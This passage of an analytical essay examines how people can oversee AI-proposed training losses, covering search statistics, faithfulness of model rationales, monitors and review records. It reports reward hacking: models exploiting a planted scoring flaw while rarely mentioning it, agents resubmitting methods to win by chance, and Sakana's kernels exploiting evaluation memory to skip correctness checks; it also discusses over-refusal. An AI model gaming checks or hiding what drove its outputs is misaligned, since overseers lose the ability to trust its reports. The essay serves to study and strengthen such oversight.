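1. A program picks an earlier algorithm as the parent. It weighs the algorithm's score, how much it differs from others, and a statistical estimate of how good its descendants could become.
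2. Gemini 3 Pro reads the parent's reflection, other entries in the archive and, where available, published research. It writes several proposals and ranks them.
3. The system implements the best proposal and checks the code against the intended design, a step the DiscoPOP search lacked.
4. The new algorithm trains Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 5,000 problems, and the system tests the result on six benchmarks.
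5. Gemini compares the training curves and scores with the parent's and adds a reflection to the archive on what probably caused the difference.

Of the 63 new algorithms, about two dozen beat GRPO on the weighted average of the six benchmarks. The best scored 52.5, compared with 47.8 for GRPO. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, it solved 13 (43.3%), compared with 8 (26.7%) for GRPO. A problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct.

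Those five problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained overall (the rounded averages differ by 4.7). On the three larger benchmarks, where the model gets one attempt per problem, scores changed by +1.2, -0.4 and -0.1 points. Even if the new algorithm lost none of the problems that GRPO solved, two equally good models would split five to nothing by chance one time in sixteen. The algorithm was also the best of 63 on the same benchmarks that guided the search, and Xia and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The gain could be real, but confirming it would require training with new seeds and testing on new problems.

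### The mechanisms behind the best algorithm

Xia and colleagues trace the best algorithm through a line of ancestors. One of them, BN-GRPO, divided rewards by their spread across the whole batch of problems and scored only 44.2. Gemini's analysis was that this diluted the signal from rare successes on hard problems. The next algorithm, AV-GRPO, introduced "analytic-variance scaling" and scored 50.9. It calculates the spread of the group as

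√(average of the squared rewards - square of the average reward).

This is the textbook formula for a standard deviation. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and a minimum value for the spread, it equals the spread GRPO already uses. If one answer in eight is correct, with rewards of 1 and 0, both methods give the correct answer an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one -0.38. With such rewards, the minimum would matter only if it were above 0.33, the smallest nonzero spread eight answers can have.

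If the code follows the printed formula, the scaling is new only relative to BN-GRPO and mostly restores what GRPO did, so it can hardly explain a gain over GRPO. AV-GRPO also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a weaker incentive for varied output, and Xia and colleagues credit the combination. These other changes, or luck, are more likely causes.

The best algorithm, VM-AV-GRPO, makes a real change by adding validity masking. Suppose four of eight answers have an invalid format and get a reward of -1, three are valid but wrong and get 0, and one is correct and gets 1. The average reward is -0.375, so without masking, each valid but wrong answer is above average and gets an advantage of +0.54. Training would then reinforce wrong answers for being properly formatted.

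With masking, only the four valid answers enter the calculation. Their average reward is 0.25, so the wrong ones get an advantage of about -0.58 and the correct one gets +1.73, while invalid answers get a fixed penalty. This removes the problem the proposal describes. It is unclear whether masking caused the further rise from 50.9 to 52.5, because the algorithm also changed how answer length affects the advantage and how training controls variety.

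The full formula contains a smoothing term that this example leaves out. The term changes the average to (sum of rewards + a) / (number of valid answers + a + b), where a and b are positive constants. As a side effect, when all eight answers are valid but wrong, each gets a negative advantage instead of the zero that GRPO would give. With a and b both set to 1, the smoothed average is 0.1 and each answer's advantage is about -0.33 before the adjustment for length.

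In another branch of the search, FA-GRPO had given such answers a fixed advantage of -0.5. According to the later analysis, the problem was that this pushed the model away from its answers without any direction. The best algorithm does something similar, so either that lesson was wrong or it did not inform the winning proposal.

### Were the reflections tested?

Xia and colleagues report no search run without reflections, so their results can't show that reflections helped. In moving from BN-GRPO to AV-GRPO, the model reversed exactly the change blamed in the analysis for the drop in score. This suggests that the analysis influenced the new proposal, but a model given only the lower score might have reversed the change too.

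In 11 of 21 rounds, the parent that led to the best descendant was not the highest-scoring of the three selected. This is an argument for keeping weaker algorithms in the search, but it doesn't show whether the stated reasons guided it. The selection rule uses scores and statistics, so it would work the same way if every reflection were blank.

In an additional experiment that tests this more directly, Xia and colleagues asked the system for algorithms that shorten the model's answers without losing accuracy. Six of ten new algorithms shortened them, and the best cut the average length by 29% while scoring 51.7. The instruction clearly shaped the proposals, many of which contain explicit terms for length. But people wrote the instruction, and the proposing model's own reflections may influence its proposals less. The algorithms also did not always achieve their stated aims. One designed for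 stable compression made answers a third longer and scored 27.8.

A proper test would compare searches run with the true reflections, with no reflections, and with reflections swapped between archive entries. *Reflect After Failure* (2026), a paper on agents that act in simulated environments, includes an ablation that keeps the reflection step but hides the scores and failure labels from the model that reflects. The same ablation in POISE would separate the benefit of writing a reflection from the benefit of basing it on evidence. Li and colleagues' work has a similar gap. Their system also passes written insights on to later prompts, but their five main ablations removed other parts of the search and kept the insights.

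### Influences that a rationale leaves out

Even if the experiments showed that GPT-4's thoughts steered its code, the thoughts could still be unfaithful. The model might also have relied on something it didn't mention, and swapping the stated reason can't reveal that.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models leave out reasons that influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

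In one experiment, researchers trained models on tasks with a planted scoring flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the settings the models mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A search over losses also rewards proposals for their scores, so this finding is a particular reason for caution about the rationales models give.

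A plausible account of a proposed loss can likewise omit a decisive influence. The most likely omissions are functions elsewhere in the prompt and published methods the model knows from training. The agents in Epoch AI's test barely acknowledged the earlier work behind their methods, which may be an example, but nobody there checked by varying that work's influence.

These percentages don't apply to proposed losses, because a multiple-choice answer either matches the hint or doesn't, while a new loss can reuse part of a formula and change the rest. GPT-4's thoughts were also only a few sentences long. Newer models often reason at length before they write a visible reply, so a "thought" field may summarize a decision they have already made. Changing the summary would then reveal little about how the model made that decision.

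None of the studies above measured faithfulness for training objectives, but a first test would be easy with the DiscoPOP prompt. GPT-4's first thought attributed the idea of a margin to support vector machines, an older classification method that uses the hinge loss. The hinge loss was also the second example in the prompt. An experimenter could start 200 new runs, remove that example from half of them, and count how many first proposals in each half use a margin. If margins became rare without the example, then the example had prompted the idea, and the experimenter could count how many of the thoughts mentioned it.

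## What readable proposals give an overseer, and where reading stops helping

An overseer can still read the loss a model proposes, even when nobody can tell whether the stated reason led the model to it. Looking at a training objective that has no readable form makes it easier to judge how useful this is.

### A loss with no formula to read

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) is a reinforcement learning method whose loss comes from a neural network called the meta-network. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a later experiment with the same framework, the meta-network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards.

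The meta-network starts with random settings, so the training targets it first gives agents are useless. Many agents train with it at once, each in its own environment. The search estimates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved their results, then adjusts it accordingly. Repeating this on 57 Atari games produced a rule called Disco57, and a larger set of 103 environments produced Disco103. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beats or rivals the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including environments not used in the search.

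Some of the DiscoRL agent's predictions have no assigned meaning. In most reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what an output stands for, such as expected future reward, but DiscoRL's meta-network can use these extra outputs in any way that helps training. Oh and colleagues therefore had to analyse the predictions to find out what they had come to represent. Some anticipated large rewards, or how varied the agent's own actions would soon be. In DiscoPOP, by contrast, anyone can look up what ρ means in the code.

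Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied an internal state in Disco103 that builds up as an agent trains and that the original analysis had left unexplained. Luo held the state at zero, froze it partway through training, or replaced it with the state from another agent's training, and measured how well the agents then learned.

On Catch, a simple game, agents scored at least 0.8 out of 1 when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. With the state held at zero, they reached that score only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000, so the state helps the rule cope with very small rewards on this game. Holding it at zero made no such difference on a version of Breakout. When Luo gave agents with very small rewards a state taken from training with very large ones, they scored 0.53 if the state could adapt and 0.02 if Luo kept restoring it.

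Answering the corresponding question about DBAQL, what happens when β changes, took a few lines of algebra and no training. Luo needed 12 training runs for each setting on Catch, and the results show that the state matters but not what it calculates. Google DeepMind has released Disco103's settings and code under an open licence, so anyone can download the rule, but they could not work out what it does by reading its numbers.

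### What readability costs

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five ways to find a new learning rule automatically. They trained neural networks to act as the rule, copied those networks into others of the same size, copied them into smaller ones, fitted formulas to the networks' outputs, and asked OpenAI's o3-mini for code in a search based on DiscoPOP's. The ratings below are theirs.

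| How the rule is made | Data from new training runs | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a neural network | High | Bad | Best |
| Copy it into a network of the same size | None extra | Bad | Good |
| Copy it into a smaller network | None extra | Bad | Good |
| Fit a formula to it | None extra | Medium | Bad |
| Ask a language model for code | Low | Good | Medium |

The language model did well when the rule had few inputs. On one part of the policy loss, its proposals did worst on the tasks used for the search but best on new tasks. But it failed badly at writing an optimizer that had to use many measurements, such as how inactive each neuron had become and how far training had progressed. In another version of that task, its best proposal did well on new tasks but closely resembled Adam, the standard optimizer it had started from.

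An overseer who insists on readable code may have to give up methods that combine many inputs. The code is also readable partly because it stays close to familiar algorithms. These conclusions are tentative because Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once.

Their interpretability rating needs more caution because it was subjective and gave the language model credit for explaining its proposals in plain text. DBAQL would score well by that standard, despite its misleading name and comments. A better test would be to remove the comments, give the code to several engineers and ask them to predict the loss and its slope for a few inputs. The share of correct predictions would measure legibility without giving credit for a good explanation.

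### What the code can settle

A reviewer who reads carefully can settle some questions about a proposed loss for good. Others need a trained model.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs affect the loss? | Code | PFL's loss ignores β |
| Which way does it push a pair? | Code and a few test values | DiscoPOP pushes ρ down at the start |
| What do the constants do? | Code and realistic values of ρ | A margin of 0.1 in DPO is negligible |
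| How much of training does the proposal change? | A comparison of the old and new programs in full | An "exploration" function also multiplied the task's reward |
| Does the gain carry over to other tasks? | Trained models | DBAQL beat DPO on MT-Bench but not on AlpacaEval |
| What got worse? | Trained models | A safer model may follow instructions less well |
| Have the model's values changed? | Trained models in unfamiliar situations | A model may start to refuse harmless requests |

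"Values" here means stable tendencies, such as putting honesty before agreement with the user. The code for a preference loss uses only log-probabilities and never refers to honesty. What the model learns from the loss depends on the answers in the data.

Even if the loss function pushes a pair in one direction, training on other pairs can still move that pair the opposite way. A reviewer who sees only the loss function can also easily misjudge the scope of a change, because they will miss a new learning rate or a different set of training pairs.

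### One loss, three models

A reader can fully understand a loss and still be unable to predict how the model it trains will behave, as an invented example shows. An engineer wants a model to refuse requests for help with violent crimes and trains it with DPO at β = 0.05. In every training pair, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer gives the requested help.

Suppose the model can respond to only two features of a request: whether its aim is harmful, and whether it contains an alarming word such as "kill". Training gives the first feature a weight a and the second a weight b. All the training requests have both features, so for every pair

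ρ = a + b,

and the loss is log(1 + exp(-0.05 × (a + b))). Only the sum matters.

Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program. The request contains the alarming word but has no harmful aim, so training has shifted the model towards refusal by b alone. The reference model would have refused 1.8% of the time, a log-odds of -4. If the model can only refuse or answer helpfully, its chance of refusing is now σ(b - 4).

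| a | b | ρ in training | Training loss | Chance of refusing the harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.474 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.474 | 73% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.474 | 99.8% |

The three models have the same loss, slope and accuracy on the training pairs. An overseer could not tell them apart by studying the DPO formula, but could probably do so by asking each model a single harmless question.

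In this toy case, someone who also knew the features could predict the outcome. Both weights start at zero and have the same gradient, so plain gradient descent raises them equally and arrives at the middle row. But a language model has billions of settings, and nobody can list its features in advance. Adding pairs in which the model should answer harmless requests that contain alarming words would lower b without changing the loss formula.

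### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

Excessive refusal was a problem in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, excessive agreement with users, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and its score combined three to five benchmarks.

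In one experiment, teams of agents developed methods for training a model to refuse harmful requests, with a single benchmark as their target. A separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. One model in the experiment answered only 6% of harmless requests, against a required 58%. The benchmark alone would have favoured the rejected methods, which closed 80.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones.

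Methods targeted at a single benchmark also generalized badly. The best method from a search on one test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On one related test it closed 2.0% of the gap, and on another it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

The main searches used several benchmarks and did better. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. But scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more.

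The agents mostly used known techniques. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 56% trained the model to imitate example answers, 28% used preference optimization, usually DPO, and 14% had the model learn from its own outputs under other conditions. To protect the model's general abilities, 63% added something to keep it near its starting point, such as ordinary training data or a penalty for drifting from the original model. Familiar parts make a method easier to read, but most of the novelty was in the data and the combinations of techniques, so someone reading only the loss formula would miss it.

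In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only the training data. About 2,400 examples brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. A reviewer who inspected only the training objective would have seen none of Sonnet 5's changes.

### Who checked the methods

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method's motivation, loss, data and settings. The system then froze the text, so the agent could not adjust its reasons to fit the score. Freezing the text also keeps those reasons separate from later explanations, which the "thought" field in the DiscoPOP log does not do. But the rules also prohibited agents from claiming any outcome, so the papers give reasons but no predictions that could be checked against the results.

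Language models reviewed the code. One monitor, running the same model as the agents, checked that a method didn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Another compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in substance or the paper left out an important detail. This check would probably have caught DBAQL's missing quantile. Any change to the code required a new approval.

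People concentrated on the benchmarks. For each one, they read about 25 test items and 25 model responses to confirm that the labels were right and the test measured the intended fault. This is a sensible use of scarce time because an error in a benchmark affects every method scored on it.

Neither monitor could judge whether a stated reason was true, and Chen and colleagues did not test each method's reasons separately. One of their published examples is the best method against deception, which closed 82% of the gap. It trains the model to correct false statements and accept true ones in otherwise identical text. According to its paper, the model must learn to respond to truth because the two cases differ only in whether the statement is true.

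Including true statements is a good idea for a control, but the statements came from fixed lists of 50 facts, such as capitals and currencies, so the model could also learn which of those pairings to accept. The method had five other kinds of training example, and any of them might have produced much of the gain. An experimenter could train without the true statements, then test the model on facts outside the lists.

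Chen and colleagues ran a broader ablation on excessive agreement with users. When agents could only use plain imitation, with any data they liked, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when they could also add a term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy, and to 26.4% with no restrictions. The objective seems to have mattered more here than the freedom to construct data. Each figure comes from a single search on a single fault, and the ablation compared families of methods, so it did not test the explanations of individual methods.

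A later check of the agents' transcripts found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of those 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Each copy of the code could pass review, because the problem was the number of attempts. A reviewer therefore needs the log of all runs as well as the code of the best one.

### More programs than a person can read

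Spending 20 minutes on each of the 1,601 methods would take one person about 530 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. A single RLDiscover search trains about 230 programs. The programs also get harder to read as a search goes on. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the complexity of each method, and the ratings rose over time for all ten faults. More complex methods scored higher overall, but mostly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score was weak or reversed, so much of the added complexity may bring no benefit.

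Reviewers who can't read every program do better to read the highest-scoring ones than a random sample. Selection favors high scores whatever their cause, so programs that exploit a fault in the test collect at the top of the ranking. Suppose five of 230 programs exploit such a fault and take the top five places. A reviewer who reads 23 programs at random has a 59% chance of missing all five, while one who reads the top five sees them all.

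The reviewer still has to recognize the fault. Chen and colleagues don't report how many errors their monitors missed, and the agents and monitors may share blind spots because they run the same model. An organization can test its own reviewers by planting known faults in working loss functions, such as a reversed sign, a constant in the wrong units or an average over the wrong pairs, and counting how many the reviewers find.

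The same test could show whether explanations make review worse. Half the reviewers would get only the code, and the other half would also get a fluent rationale for what it was meant to do. If the rationale cut the share of faults found from 80% to 60%, about 80 reviews in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Reviewers should include both people and models, since a monitor that reads a persuasive paper alongside the code could be misled too.

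### The AI CUDA Engineer

In a public case from February 2025, everyone could read the code, but the evaluation was faulty. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a Sakana AI system in which language models write kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The system compared each kernel's output with that of the standard PyTorch software, then rewrote the correct kernels to make them faster.

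Lange and colleagues reported faster kernels for 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks and speedups of more than 50x on a few operations. They released over 17,000 kernels as a "verified" dataset, with a website for inspecting them.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels and found that the system was cheating the evaluation. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem within four days of the report's date. In a statement quoted in the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

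Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that the system used, lists similar problems that are common ways for generated kernels to get undeserved scores. In one, the kernel does nothing, and the evaluation reads its output from reused memory. More generally, an agent that repeatedly tests and rewrites code can improve an easily computed measure without improving the real objective. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls this a central failure mode of such systems.

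A kernel like this is hard to judge on its own because the fault also involves the evaluation code. The reviewer has to read that code too and work out what it would do with a kernel that calculated nothing. Extreme results are a good place to start. A speedup of 50 times over widely used software needs an explanation of how the time was saved, and KernelBench's makers now publish guidance on checking whether a claimed speed is plausible.

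Sakana AI later built a stricter evaluation, which it describes in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The benchmark has more varied tests, and language models look for incorrect kernels before the hardware tests. The paper reports that these models classify incorrect kernels accurately.

### Auditable code and unearned trust

The kernels support two opposing views of readable proposals. One is that executable code lets people audit AI-designed training. An outsider found the fault within days, which would have been much harder if Sakana AI had released only a table of speedups. Anyone can still read the record of the DiscoPOP search and find the missing minus sign in its label-smoothing loss, without the original chips or access to GPT-4. Li and colleagues found out which components their winning programs really used by reading the code that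 ran.

The other view is that readable proposals invite unearned trust. Sakana AI wrongly called the kernels verified even though their code was readable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the related argument that AI systems doing alignment research, even if none is trying to sabotage it, may produce compelling results with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. In Epoch AI's test, polished write-ups described mechanisms that did very little, which is a small example of how this could begin.

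The two views are compatible. Readable code makes checking easier, but someone still has to check, and a good explanation can make that seem unnecessary. The risk is greatest for claims that can't be verified by reading the code, such as how the trained model will behave. A reviewer who understands every line of a loss may feel that they also understand the model, and the refusal example shows why they don't.

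One easy safeguard is to have the reviewer read the code before the model's rationale. The reviewer receives the code with neutral names and no comments, writes down what it computes, and then compares that description with the rationale.

### A review record

The record below puts the main evidence about a proposed loss on one page, with PADLL as the example. Its entries follow the order of the work, so the reviewer's description comes before the model's rationale. The predicted effect must be recorded before the next training run, and entries with no evidence stay in the record to show what is missing.

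| Entry | PADLL |
|---|---|
| Code | 0.9 × log(1 + exp(-βρ)) when ρ is zero or above, and half of that when ρ is negative; β = 0.05. It replaces DPO's loss and leaves the rest of the recipe alone. |
| Reviewer's own description | DPO with half weight on pairs where the model has moved towards the rejected answer. The 0.9 has almost no effect with AdamW. The loss drops when a pair slips below zero, so a falling average can mislead. |
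| Model's rationale | Choices "heavily mismatched with the reference" may be outliers or errors, so they should count for less. |
| Match with the code | Partial. The code does discount misranked pairs, but slight and severe mismatches get the same discount. |
| Predicted effect | GPT-4 gave no figure. Prediction for the next runs: PADLL's lead over DPO grows as the share of flipped labels rises from 0 to 30%. A constant lead would count against the rationale. |
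| Scores so far | MT-Bench: 7.941, against 7.888 for DPO. AlpacaEval win rate: 14.07%, against 11.23%. |
| Seeds | One training run. Confirming the MT-Bench lead would take about 55 runs of each loss, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. |
| Ablation | Only the comparison with DPO. Still to do: halve the weight of randomly chosen pairs, and train DPO with β at 0.033. |
| Behavioural tests | Chat and Reddit summaries. PADLL trailed DPO by 6.7 points on one of four summary measures. No published results on honesty, harmful requests or refusal of harmless ones. |
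| Decision | Continue testing. Do not adopt as the default loss. |
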